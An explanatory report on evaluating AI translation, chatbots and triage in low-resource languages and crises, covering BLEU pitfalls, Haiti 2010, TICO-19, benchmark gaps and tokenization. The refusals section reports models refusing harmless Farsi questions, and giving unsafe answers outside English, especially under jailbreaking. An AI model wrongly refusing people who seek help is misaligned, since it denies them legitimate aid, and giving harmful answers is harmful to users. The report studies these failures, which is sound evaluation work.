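# Evaluating AI systems in low-resource languages and crisis settings after deployment

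## What is being evaluated, and why is it hard?

Aid agencies, hospitals and governments use translation systems, chatbots and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to communicate with refugees, patients and disaster survivors. Many of these people speak languages with little digital text for training or testing AI. Evaluating such a system means finding out how often it is right for the people who depend on it, and whether that changes over time.

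Suppose a laboratory finds bacteria in the tap water of a reception centre for asylum seekers on a Friday evening. Most of the residents read Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia with its own script. A staff member types "Do not drink the tap water" into a translation tool, prints the result and tapes it to the kitchen door. Nobody on the staff can read the translation, and few residents could read the English original. If the tool has dropped the word "not", probably no one will notice until somebody falls ill.

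To check the tool beforehand, an evaluator needs *ground truth*, which is a set of answers or labels that people treat as correct, to score the output against. For translation, this is usually a *reference translation* by a human. *Pre-deployment testing* means running the tool on sentences that have these references before anyone relies on it. *Field evaluation* uses real users, real messages or the real working environment, for instance by asking residents what they thought the notice meant. *Monitoring* repeats a measurement while the tool is in use to catch changes. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs or conditions in the test and those in use. For example, a tool that did well on encyclopedia articles may do worse on a hurried notice full of room numbers.

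A *low-resource language* is one with little digital text, speech or annotated data (examples that people have labelled) for training and testing AI. Even a language with millions of speakers can be low-resource. Over 11 million people speak Haitian Creole natively, according to *Data-adaptive Transfer Learning for Translation* (2022), but social pressure leads many Haitians to write in French instead, and the government did not formalise a writing system until the 20th century. Spelling also varies. The word *mwen* ("I" or "my") can appear as *m'*, *'m* or plain *m*, which makes a small stock of text effectively smaller. LT4CPR, an American research project on language technology for crises, reports that a few dozen languages, out of more than 6,500, have benefited from advances in the field.

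### Four uses and what an error costs

The example involves translating notices, where errors are dangerous mainly because neither the sender nor the reader can see them. Responders also need to read translated messages from the public, where the typical error is losing a detail. During a simulated earthquake in Colombia, a volunteer found that the software was translating the names of neighbourhoods such as Salitre, which a rescuer would have needed untranslated.

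A chatbot that answers questions can also fail by giving the wrong asylum deadline or dose of medicine in perfect Tigrinya, and the good grammar makes the mistake harder to suspect.

Sorting messages by urgency, or *triage*, can go wrong in two ways, and guarding against one makes the other more likely. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, one text message reported a woman giving birth in a district called Delmas 31, and another said the General Hospital had less than 24 hours of supplies. Ranking such messages too low delays help, but if a system ranks every message high, responders still have to sort them all themselves.

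Speech recognition matters for people who cannot read or type. If the software transcribes a street name or number incorrectly, a translator or triage system that receives the transcript will process the wrong one.

### Scoring translations

Evaluators usually score translation with BLEU and chrF++, which both run from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with a reference translation. BLEU calculates what share of the output's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. chrF++ compares runs of one to six characters, plus single words and word pairs. It measures both the share of the output found in the reference and the share of the reference found in the output, and gives the second more weight. Because chrF++ compares characters, it gives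 partial credit to a word with the right stem but the wrong ending.

Take the reference "Do not drink the water from the taps", and two outputs. (The example is in English so that the arithmetic is visible. The same thing happens in Tigrinya.)

| Output | Meaning | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do drink the water from the taps | Opposite | 73 | 84 |
| Tap water is not safe to drink | Correct | 0 | 26 |

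The reference contains all 7 of the first output's single words, 5 of its 6 word pairs, 4 of its 5 triples and 3 of its 4 four-word sequences. Those fractions multiply to one half, and the fourth root of one half is 0.84. The penalty for being one word shorter than the reference lowers the score to 0.73, reported as 73. The second output shares three words with the reference but no pairs, so its BLEU score is zero (some software adds a small correction to avoid exact zeros).

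*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rule of thumb from Google's documentation for interpreting BLEU scores. A score below 10 is "almost useless", 10 to 19 is "hard to get the gist", 30 to 40 is understandable to good, and above 60 is "quality often better than human". On this scale, the notice that poisons people would be rated excellent and the safe one worthless.

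This test is slightly unfair because evaluators normally compute BLEU over hundreds or thousands of sentences, where oddities partly average out. Bansal and colleagues cite evidence that both scores correlate well with human judgement, though they also acknowledge the weakness with paraphrase. The scores are therefore reasonable for comparing two systems on a large test set, but almost no help in deciding whether a particular notice is safe to put on a door.

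### Scoring alarms

For triage the usual measures are *recall*, the share of truly urgent messages that the system catches, and *precision*, the share of flagged messages that really are urgent. Imagine 1,000 messages, 50 of them urgent:

| | System flags it | System does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent | 40 | 10 |
| Not urgent | 40 | 910 |

Recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is 40 out of 80, or 50%. The system labels 950 messages correctly, but a system that never flags anything would also get 950 right, so accuracy is a poor guide when urgent messages are rare.

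Recall also takes much more work to measure than precision. A reviewer who knows the language can measure precision by reading the 80 flagged messages, but measuring recall requires finding the 10 urgent messages among the 920 that the system did not flag.

### From Haiti to language models

The field's founding case is the earthquake that struck Haiti on 12 January 2010. Emergency services were out of action, but most mobile phones soon worked again, and people could text a free number, 4636, to ask for help. Most responders could not read Creole. *Crisis MT* (Lewis, Munro and Vogel, 2011) describes how about 2,000 volunteers who spoke Creole or French translated, categorised and mapped some 80,000 messages.

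On 19 January a colleague in the relief effort emailed Microsoft's translation team to ask for a Haitian Creole machine translation system. *Haitian Creole* (Lewis, 2010) reports that nobody on the team knew the language and that they had no data in it. They collected the Bible, government documents, phrases left over from an abandoned speech project at Carnegie Mellon University and, later, text messages sent to 4636. Within a couple of days they found a fluent speaker with linguistic training. The system was statistical, meaning that it learned word and phrase correspondences from sentences paired with their translations, and it took about four and a half days from request to release. Microsoft (2010) announced it on 24 January and called it "experimental".

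Lewis reports a BLEU score of 29.89 into English and 18.30 out of English, so the system translated requests for help better than replies. These scores come from a version that had been through months of updates, and Lewis gives none for the January release. Lankford and Way (2024) therefore get the order wrong in *Leveraging LLMs for MT in Crisis Scenarios* when they describe the scores as high enough for the system to be deployed. The test set contained 550 sentences from the old Carnegie Mellon material and only 36 real text messages, and a human evaluation was still under way.

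Creole was also an easy case. Lewis, Munro and Vogel stress that earlier projects had left a surprising amount of data, and that Creole words change form very little. The same amount of text would have been less useful for training a system in a language where each word takes many forms. So the five-day build is weak evidence of what a team could do in five days for a randomly chosen language.

Claims about lives saved in Haiti need more care than they usually get. The organisers of the *First Workshop on Language Technologies for Crisis Preparedness and Response*, a workshop of the field's main scholarly body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), wrote in their call for papers that language technologies there were "responsible for saving 1,000s of lives", but gave no source. *Crowdsourced translation for emergency response in Haiti* (Munro, 2010) makes an early, smaller claim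 and credits people. It reports that, according to the responders, the 4636 service, which relied on volunteer translators, "saved hundreds of lives". Munro coordinated those volunteers, and gives no count or method. A post on the crisis-mapping blog iRevolutions also gives a figure of hundreds, but attributes it to the US Marine Corps and credits an online map of urgent reports.

Machine translation played a modest part in this. One volunteer built a dictionary-based program that some translators used, but Lewis, Munro and Vogel state that the statistical engines played no direct role in translating the text messages. In a sample of 200 entries from Microsoft's logs, they judged about 5% of the Creole traffic to be relief-related, which they think is an underestimate. According to ICT4Peace's *Haiti*, by 23 January, the day before Microsoft's announcement, the government had declared the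 search for survivors over and rescuers had found 132 people alive in the rubble. The claim that "hundreds" of lives were saved could still be true, since water, food and hospital supplies save lives too. But in 2012 Munro summarised a fuller study on his blog, Jungle Light Speed, and concluded that no new technologies played a significant role in the 4636 effort. The claim that language technology saved "thousands" has no source that anyone can check.

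During the COVID-19 pandemic, *TICO-19* (Anastasopoulos, Cattelan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public test set of 3,071 English sentences, which professionals translated into 35 languages. Half of the sentences come from Wikipedia (1,538) and most of the rest from medical research articles (939). The others come from travel advice, official announcements, news and a set of 141 conversational medical phrases. These medical phrases are from the Carnegie Mellon collection that was also used to build the Haitian system.

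TICO-19 remains the standard test for crisis translation. Nine of its original 35 languages are widely shared, such as French, Arabic and Swahili. Another 18, including Tigrinya, Dinka and Somali, were ranked as high priority by the charity Translators without Borders because of the volume of requests it was getting. The last eight are large Asian languages such as Bengali and Tamil. Every sentence appears in every language, so a developer can test Amharic to Oromo as readily as English to French. Bansal and colleagues count 37 languages after later additions.

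*LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) traces the development of machine translation from hand-written rules through statistical and then neural systems to large language models, which can translate, answer questions and sort messages without a separate system for each task. Evaluators therefore have more to test. Meta's Llama 3.2 officially supports eight languages, but a relief organisation can still use it to triage messages in others. When Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested its smallest version on one scenario in 30 languages, its urgency labels ranged from "Not Urgent" to "Critical", while human raters stayed consistent.

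Researchers have been slow to study the multilingual side of crisis work. *Tapping into Social Media in Crisis* (Lewis, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 355 papers from a five-year period, and almost none dealt with translation. ACL scheduled its first workshop on crisis language technology for 9 November 2026, nearly 17 years after the earthquake.

### Three difficulties that compound

Evaluators have few correct answers to test against, and those that exist often don't resemble the messages a system will receive in a crisis. Lewis had 36 real messages. TICO-19 is far bigger, but only 104 of its 2,100 test sentences are conversational, and none is a plea for help. Ticona and Anastasopoulos found no comparable collection of translated text for any crisis other than an epidemic, so an evaluator preparing for a flood has to use sentences about disease.

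Qualified reviewers are scarce too. The TICO-19 team wanted a second professional to edit every translation, but they skipped this step for a few languages, such as Dinka, because even a first translation was hard to produce. Somali, Dari, Khmer, Amharic and three others needed several rounds of work to reach an acceptable standard, mostly because translators without medical training misread the English and resorted to translating word for word. Six years later, Bansal and colleagues still list the difficulty of finding evaluators for some of these languages as a limitation of their study.

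Timing also makes evaluation hard, because tests can come months after a crisis begins and systems change after they are tested. The TICO-19 partners first met on 20 March 2020 and published in early July, which was remarkably fast, but by then the virus had infected more than ten million people. WMT's *EMNLP 2011 Sixth Workshop* (2011) hosted a shared test on real Haitian text messages, which went out to participants on 14 March 2011, fourteen months after the earthquake. On identical sentences, Google's chrF++ score for Somali into English fell from 58 in 2023 to 37 in 2025 and was back at 59 in 2026, so a test result from one year could badly mislead someone choosing a tool in the next.

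These shortages make each other harder to fix. Human readers could correct a score that penalizes paraphrase, but there are too few of them. Without a second reader, an error in a Dinka reference translation can go unnoticed and count against every system that gets the sentence right. Replacing an outdated test set requires people who know both languages to write a new one in the first days of the emergency, when the relief effort needs those same people. In Haiti, Munro wrote, no professional translators of Creole "were sitting idle", and writing reference translations would have taken them away from the messages.

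## How much worse do models perform in low-resource languages?

The gap depends on the model and the language. As of late 2026, the strongest models answer translated exam questions almost as well in Swahili and Yoruba as in English. Smaller models, which an aid agency might run on its own computers, are still less accurate in those languages than in English, sometimes much less. In some languages that most tests leave out, even the strongest models do little better than guessing.

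### Exam questions

Most multilingual tests translate the same English questions into every language. Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLU-ProX*, put 11,829 exam questions into 29 languages and tested 36 models. The questions have ten options, so guessing gets about 10% right. These are some of the percentages:

| Language | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
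| English | 79.8 | 79.5 | 65.7 | 66.5 |
| Hindi | 74.5 | 77.5 | 55.4 | 58.4 |
| Swahili | 71.9 | 75.0 | 49.0 | 52.8 |
| Zulu | 65.0 | 67.3 | 33.6 | 40.7 |
| Yoruba | 53.4 | 57.0 | 31.6 | 32.4 |
| Wolof | 43.2 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 8.8 |

Gemma's Wolof score is worse than guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Averages across languages hide most of the gap between Wolof and English. GPT-4.1 averages 72.7% over the 29 languages, only seven points below its English score, but an agency working in Senegal, where most people speak Wolof, would be using it in a language where it scores 37 points below English.

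*AfroBench* (2023) covers 64 African languages and 15 kinds of task, and later updates added models such as GPT-4o. It found that models performed much worse in these languages than in English, though the gap was smaller for commercial models. All the general-purpose models did worse than systems trained for the specific task.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026. For newer ones, the best scores by language come from Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page that gives each model's score as a percentage of its own English score. The table compares the page as it stood in November 2026 with an October 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, for the company's largest and smallest listed models:

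| Language | Opus 4 (2025) | Fable 5.2 (2026) | Haiku 3.5 (2025) | Haiku 5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 96.7 | 99.4 | 80.1 | 96.6 |
| Bengali | 95.2 | 99.2 | 72.9 | 95.4 |
| Swahili | 89.5 | 99.2 | 64.7 | 94.0 |
| Yoruba | 78.9 | 98.5 | 46.1 | 87.0 |

The comparison is approximate because the two versions use different translations of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a standard set of exam questions. The newer translation, Global-MMLU, covers 42 languages. But a rise from 79% to 98.5% in Yoruba is probably too big for the change of translation to explain.

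Reporting a model's score in another language as a percentage of its English score can make the gap look smaller than it is. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly in English, 98.5% of that score is 93.6%. The model then gets about 64 questions in 1,000 wrong instead of 50, which is over a quarter more errors.

Developers have been slower to report the performance gap for low-resource languages in system cards, the documents that describe a model's test results. Anthropic first included it in the February 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports an average of 94.0% on Global-MMLU but no scores by language.

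Google's models show a similar pattern in Southeast Asia. *DeepSEA* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored above 92% in mathematics and 83% in science in all 12 languages tested. The smaller Gemma 3 27B fell to 68.8% in mathematics in Ilocano, a language of the Philippines. Reading was harder than arithmetic, and question-answering scores were lowest in Burmese, Khmer and Lao.

Choosing an answer on a multiple-choice test also takes less skill than writing one. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate text through a series of languages and back, and a model judge scored the final text. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 on routes through high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource routes, where the next best model scored 64.4. However, *M-GATE* (2026) found that the gap in translation narrows with successive model releases.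 The low-resource average rose from 0.33 to 0.51 on a normalised scale, and the best recent models reached about 0.74.

The performance gap is narrowing, but the evidence is strongest for multiple-choice questions in languages that developers already test. Anthropic's table of 15 languages does not include Tigrinya, Lingala or Burmese.

### Languages that most tests leave out

More than 350 researchers in over 65 countries wrote *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge. Its revised version tests models from early 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One part has 103 four-option questions translated from English into 131 language varieties. For the other part, native speakers wrote 100 two-option questions per language, many about local food or customs.

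On the translated questions at least one model reached 90% in all but six varieties. Some of the exceptions are severe. The table gives the best result of any model, including two languages that do well on the translated part and badly on the local one:

| Language | Translated questions (guessing: 25%) | Local questions (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau Malagasy (Madagascar) | 95 | 76 |
| Lingala (Congo) | 92 | 72 |
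| Urhobo (Nigeria) | 66 | 89 |
| Isoko (Nigeria) | 60 | 96 |
| Idoma (Nigeria) | 37 | 75 |
| Ekpeye (Nigeria) | 33 | 65 |

The Lingala result is worse than it looks, because a guess is more likely to be right with two options than with four. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't have the answer, a score of 92% with four options means it can answer about 89% of the questions without guessing, while 72% with two options means it can answer only about 44%. With 100 questions, the 72% could be off by nine points either way, and the local questions are harder in some languages than in others, so the comparison is imprecise.

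Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, do worse. The best one tested, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 88.1% on the translated questions in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages. All of these results probably overstate how well the models perform, because the test only included languages for which native speakers volunteered, and most of the volunteers were language technology researchers. Languages without such researchers are likely to have less digital text too.

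### Where the gap comes from

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text in huge collections, mostly web pages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that French makes up 4.3% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive, which counts as a high share. In a low-resource language, the word for "dehydration" may appear only a few times in the training text, perhaps in several spellings, so the model has little to learn its meaning from. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that accuracy rose with each increase in resource level. The best model got 98.9% right in the best-resourced languages, while every model scored between 60% and 69% in the least-resourced group, on a test where guessing gets 50%.

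Tokenizers, which cut text into pieces called tokens before the model processes it, add to the problem. A tokenizer's vocabulary is made up of sequences that were frequent in the text used to build it, so a common English word is usually one token, while a word in a rarer language may be split into several fragments that mean little on their own. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 pieces of programming help and counted the tokens. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English, and Yoruba 2.37 times.

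Take a collection of health guidance that is 60,000 tokens long in English, and assume that the same ratios apply:

| | English | Bengali | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 60,000 | 93,600 | 142,200 |
| Fits in a 128,000-token window? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cost to process once, at $2.50 per million tokens | 15 cents | 23 cents | 36 cents |

The window is the most text the model can take in at once. In Yoruba, the last tenth of the guidance would not fit, leaving no room for a question. The true ratios for health guidance could well be higher, because the programming texts kept English error names. When Roy and colleagues excluded Bengali items containing a lot of English, the ratio for longer texts rose from 1.50 to 1.79. The Yoruba figure is less certain because it is based on machine translations that had only a basic check.

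Small models that run offline can have much worse tokenizers. Bengali needed about 4.5 times as many tokens as English with the Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B tokenizers. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports the most extreme figure, 19 times as many tokens for Shan, a language of Myanmar, as for English with the tokenizer used by GPT-2 and GPT-3. Languages in non-Latin scripts usually need the most tokens, but Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet, also needs many, probably because of its tone marks and the dots under its letters. Extra tokens directly increase cost and take up space in the context window, but how much they reduce accuracy is less clear. Roy and colleagues note that a model with an inefficient tokenizer can still give useful answers.

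A model can also produce a fact in one language but not in another. In Xuan and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 answered about 80% of the questions correctly in English and 43% of the same questions in Wolof, so it got more than a third of them right in English but wrong in Wolof. That could mean that it misread the Wolof, or that it interpreted the question correctly but could not retrieve the answer. One way to tell would be to have the model translate each question into English first. If both the translation and the English answer are right, the model failed to retrieve a fact it had learned. The Lingala result suggests another problem, since the models could evidently read Lingala but their training data may not have included the local facts in any language.

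The last cause is instruction training, in which developers take a model that has learned from raw text and train it further on example instructions and answers and on feedback about its responses. If most of this material is in English, the model learns to be an assistant mainly in English. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* found that base models, which have not had this training, did better than the versions that had, and by a wider margin in languages with fewer resources.

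Models sometimes reply in the wrong language, and even a correct answer is useless to someone who can't read it. One model tested by Vij and colleagues answered 35% of Farsi prompts in English. When prompted in Cantonese, one of the two models replied entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin another 42% of the time.

### Does instruction training make models stable?

In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) view instruction training much more favourably. They conclude that this training, which they call "alignment", explains why some models stay reliable across languages, and that scale does not.

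Six models had to answer yes or no to whether a text mentioned a human rights violation, such as the killing of civilians or torture. The first dataset had 1,000 Telegram posts in Russian and Ukrainian about the war in Ukraine, half of them mentioning a violation. The second had 1,000 English news reports, half of them about attacks on human rights defenders. Each model labelled every text several times, with the instructions in a different language each time, which produced 78,000 labels in total. The instructions for the Telegram posts were in English, Russian, Ukrainian, Chinese, Lingala and Burmese. For the news reports, Arabic and Hindi replaced Ukrainian.

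Only the instructions changed language. No model ever had to classify a post written in Lingala or Burmese.

The main accuracy score is F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Nemkova and colleagues add four measures of stability:

- The *Language Robustness Score* is 1 − σ/μ, where μ is the mean F1 across instruction languages and σ is the standard deviation. A score of 1 means that F1 never changes. For Gemini it is 1 − 0.0111/0.7996, or 0.986.
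- *Calibration Deviation* takes the share of harmless posts that the model flags and the share of violations that it misses, and averages the absolute difference between the two over the languages. Lower is better.
- *Decision Bias* is the share of posts that the model flags minus the true share, which is 0.5.
- The *Language Stability Score* compares the labels under English instructions with those under each other language. It gives the share of languages in which a statistical test (McNemar's) finds no significant shift towards "yes" or "no". Changes that cancel out therefore count as stable.

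| Model | Mean F1 | Language Robustness | Calibration Deviation | Language Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

The first four models fairly consistently flagged too few posts, by about 12 percentage points, while Llama and Mistral varied between flagging too few and too many. With instructions in Lingala and Burmese, Claude scored an F1 of 0.83, Gemini 0.80 and DeepSeek 0.78. Llama and Mistral scored below 0.60 and flagged more than 80% of the harmless posts. Flagging every post would give an F1 of 0.67 on these datasets.

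Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. According to the text, all four of the stronger models score above 0.75, but GPT-4.1 mini's mean F1 is 0.69. The calibration column has a bigger problem and deserves little weight as it stands. GPT-4.1 mini flagged about 4% of harmless posts and missed about 45% of violations. By the published formula, its deviation should be about 0.41, close to Mistral's, but the table lists 0.033. The column may instead show how much the error rates vary between languages.

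The experiment can't show the main claim, that alignment matters and scale does not, because Nemkova and colleagues describe all six models as instruction-tuned, which leaves no model without that training to compare with. Size could also explain the whole difference in stability, since the two unstable models have only 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), against 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3.

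Nemkova and colleagues group DeepSeek-V3 with the commercial models, although its weights are free to download, and then advise agencies that a larger open-weight model will not give them commercial reliability. But DeepSeek-V3 was the only large open-weight model in the study, and its robustness score of 0.96 was the same as GPT-4.1 mini's. The Language Stability Score doesn't separate the commercial group from the open-weight group either, since DeepSeek ties with Mistral at the bottom and Claude ties with Llama.

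Other studies suggest that size does affect accuracy. When Xuan and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of 4 and 32 billion parameters, the larger one scored 12.6 points higher in English and 20.5 points higher in Wolof. *Global PIQA* found that open-weight models improved steadily with size until about 30 to 40 billion parameters. Neither result rules out a benefit from instruction training. Separating the two effects would require testing base and instruction-trained versions of the same model at several sizes.

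The study gives agencies good reason not to write instructions in Lingala for a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model of that generation. But they rarely need to, since staff can use whichever language works best. The harder problem is getting a model to understand posts written in Lingala, and the study has no evidence on that.

### Refusals and harmful answers

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training can work poorly in languages other than English. *Aya Model* (2024) cites several earlier studies in which models made safe in English gave unsafe answers to the same requests in other languages.

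The broadest government test, reported by Vij and colleagues, was a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and similar offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts. Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but the report does not identify which model received which score. Scores in every language were within about 10 to 15 points of English.

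The differences don't simply follow the amount of text available in each language. Both models were weakest against jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules). At least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Kiswahili (Swahili), and the same was true in Japanese and Korean, which have plenty of text. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in other languages, scoring 8 and 14 points below their best language.

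Some of the failures were in the details of the advice. When the user asked how to respond to a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms, the English answer recommended avoiding contact and telling the authorities, while the Farsi answer recommended talking to the neighbour. In 21 of the 496 Farsi cases, the English answer was acceptable but the Farsi answer was not.

Wrongful refusals also differ by language. One model often refused harmless Farsi questions about intellectual property but was less cautious in English. Wrongful refusals may matter more in an aid chatbot, because people in trouble have to mention violence, smugglers or false papers to get help.

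A model can also score well on safety because it fails at the task. In one French test, the model was supposed to decode a hidden question and then decline to discuss it. It decoded the question wrongly, and this counted as acceptable. Nonsensical answers were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, so some of the apparent safety in those languages may disappear as models improve.

The results come from a single run, and most languages had few annotators (Farsi had one). Control over the test was also uneven. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Kenya annotated the Kiswahili responses and wrote the chapter on them, but did not choose the models or define the measures. It also has no documented right to repeat the evaluation.

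A smaller experiment also found more unsafe answers outside English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. It counted no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, with five to eight in each. Zero out of 75 is still compatible with a true English rate of up to about 4%. A small guardrail model (a component that checks text against a written policy) labelled the answers. Such models can be less accurate in African languages, so the true counts could be higher or lower.

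### What a translated test can show

Translating the same questions into every language prevents gaps in scores that come from one language having harder topics. A gap could still come from poor translation, though, rather than from the model being weak in the language. Professional translators rated the accuracy of Xuan and colleagues' questions at 4.90 out of 5 in Korean, 4.14 in Wolof and 4.06 in Yoruba, so poorer translation may explain some of the gap in Wolof and Yoruba.

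Some questions cannot be translated. *Global PIQA* dropped one about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east and west. Laws also differ between countries. A prompt in the government test was written as if T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" were still under copyright, but the annotators applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired.

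It is also easy to read too much into a small gap. Fable 5.2's 98.5% in Yoruba shows that it can answer questions translated from an English-language exam, but not that it writes Yoruba people find clear or knows how a Nigerian clinic works. Translated prompts also don't look much like real messages. The Farsi prompts in the government test were in formal Farsi, while people chatting with a model might well use informal Farsi, which is substantially different.

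Models sometimes do well on local knowledge, though. On MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English, Anthropic reports an average of 93.0% for Fable 5.1, a point below its Global-MMLU average. But the Indian languages in the test, such as Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, each have tens of millions of speakers and far more digital text than Lingala.

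## How well do AI systems handle crisis messages across languages?

AI systems can usually give an English-speaking responder the gist of a message in a low-resource language, but they are much worse at writing the reply. AI systems are also unreliable at triage. On real messages to a maternal health organisation in India, four fairly strong models missed about a third of the emergencies on average, even in English. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent results are from May and June 2026, and many of the models tested were small or cheap versions.

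### Is machine translation usable?

In 2026, Bansal and colleagues ran TICO-19's pandemic test sentences through two translation services, Google Translate and Microsoft Translator, and five language models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. The test covers 36 languages, each paired with English, and counts Eritrean and Ethiopian Tigrinya separately. To save time and money, the team turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering. With reasoning on, the mini version was slow and expensive and returned blank output in low-resource languages.

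A translation system counts as usable for a language if it scores above 30 in BLEU and above 45 in chrF++. A system that passes only one threshold is borderline, and one that passes neither is unusable. The BLEU threshold comes from Google's scale for interpreting BLEU scores. The chrF++ threshold comes from an earlier translation project, which used it as a minimum when looking for toxic language in translations.

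Taking the best system for each language, the published scores give these totals:

| | Usable | Borderline | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | 31 | 4 | 1 |
| Out of English | 14 | 13 | 9 |

For translation into English, at least one system passes both thresholds in 14 of the 19 priority languages tested, and only Dinka fails completely. Bansal and colleagues write that around half of the priority languages are fully usable in this direction, but their scores imply a higher share.

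In translation from English, only Khmer and Lingala pass among those 19 languages, and both results are doubtful. Khmer doesn't put spaces between words, so the BLEU calculation compares characters instead of words, which tends to give higher scores. For Lingala, Microsoft has a BLEU score of 44 and the next best system has 16. Microsoft's Lingala score is also much higher from English than into English (31), while nearly every other language shows the opposite. One possible explanation is that Microsoft's training data overlapped with the test, but the study doesn't examine this for Lingala.

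The doubt about Lingala matters because Swahili, Lingala and Arabic are the only African languages that the study rates usable in both directions. Africa also has the greatest need for a system that works in an epidemic. According to figures that Bansal and colleagues cite, 32% of natural disasters in Africa between 1995 and 2022 were biological, compared with 6% in Asia.

### Reading and replying

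The table shows the best system's BLEU and chrF++ scores in each direction:

| Language | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 48 / 68 | 37 / 62 |
| Hausa | 40 / 60 | 29 / 53 |
| Somali | 40 / 59 | 18 / 47 |
| Amharic | 38 / 61 | 13 / 36 |
| Ethiopian Tigrinya | 31 / 57 | 7 / 25 |
| Dinka | 14 / 34 | 4 / 25 |

AI systems translate from Amharic into English better than from English into Amharic, because they are then writing in English, the language with by far the most training data. The notice about tap water in the reception centre would need translation in the weaker direction. Staff could probably get the gist of a translated note from a Tigrinya-speaking resident, but the best system's translations into Tigrinya fall in the band labelled "almost useless" on Google's scale.

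Some of the gap arises because BLEU heavily penalizes wrong word endings. Translation from English into Zulu scores 20 on BLEU, well below the threshold, but 54 on chrF++, well above it. For Amharic and Tigrinya, though, chrF++ scores drop sharply too.

Google was the best choice for most languages, but Microsoft did best from English into Hausa, and Gemini scored best from Oromo, Eritrean Tigrinya and Sorani Kurdish into English. When asked for Kurmanji, a form of Kurdish with a different script, the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote Sorani, while GPT-5.4 mini correctly wrote Kurmanji. An agency therefore can't rely on a test in one language to choose a product for all of them.

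The study also does not cover translation between two non-English languages. An aid organisation that works in French, as much of Doctors Without Borders does, would need to know how well a system translates from French into Lingala.

### How good is "usable"?

To check the thresholds, four people rated English output against the English reference on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 3 meant that the necessary information would get through but might need checking. The raters didn't need to know the source languages, which were Hindi, Lingala, Eritrean Tigrinya and Dinka. These are the results for the two languages near the thresholds, with 168 sentences per row:

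| System and source language | BLEU / chrF++ | Rating by the rule | Sentences rated 3 or more | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Lingala | 31 / 52 | Usable | 76% | 7% |
| Gemini, Lingala | 27 / 49 | Borderline | 81% | 7% |
| Microsoft, Eritrean Tigrinya | 23 / 47 | Borderline | 66% | 11% |
| Gemini, Eritrean Tigrinya | 27 / 53 | Borderline | 85% | 7% |

The only system in the table that passes both thresholds did worse with human readers than two of the borderline systems. About one in 14 of its sentences had a critical error, such as nonsense or a mistake with consequences for someone's health. One of Gemini's mistakes in Lingala turned a sentence about Pakistan not evacuating its citizens from China into one about Pakistan launching its own person into space with China.

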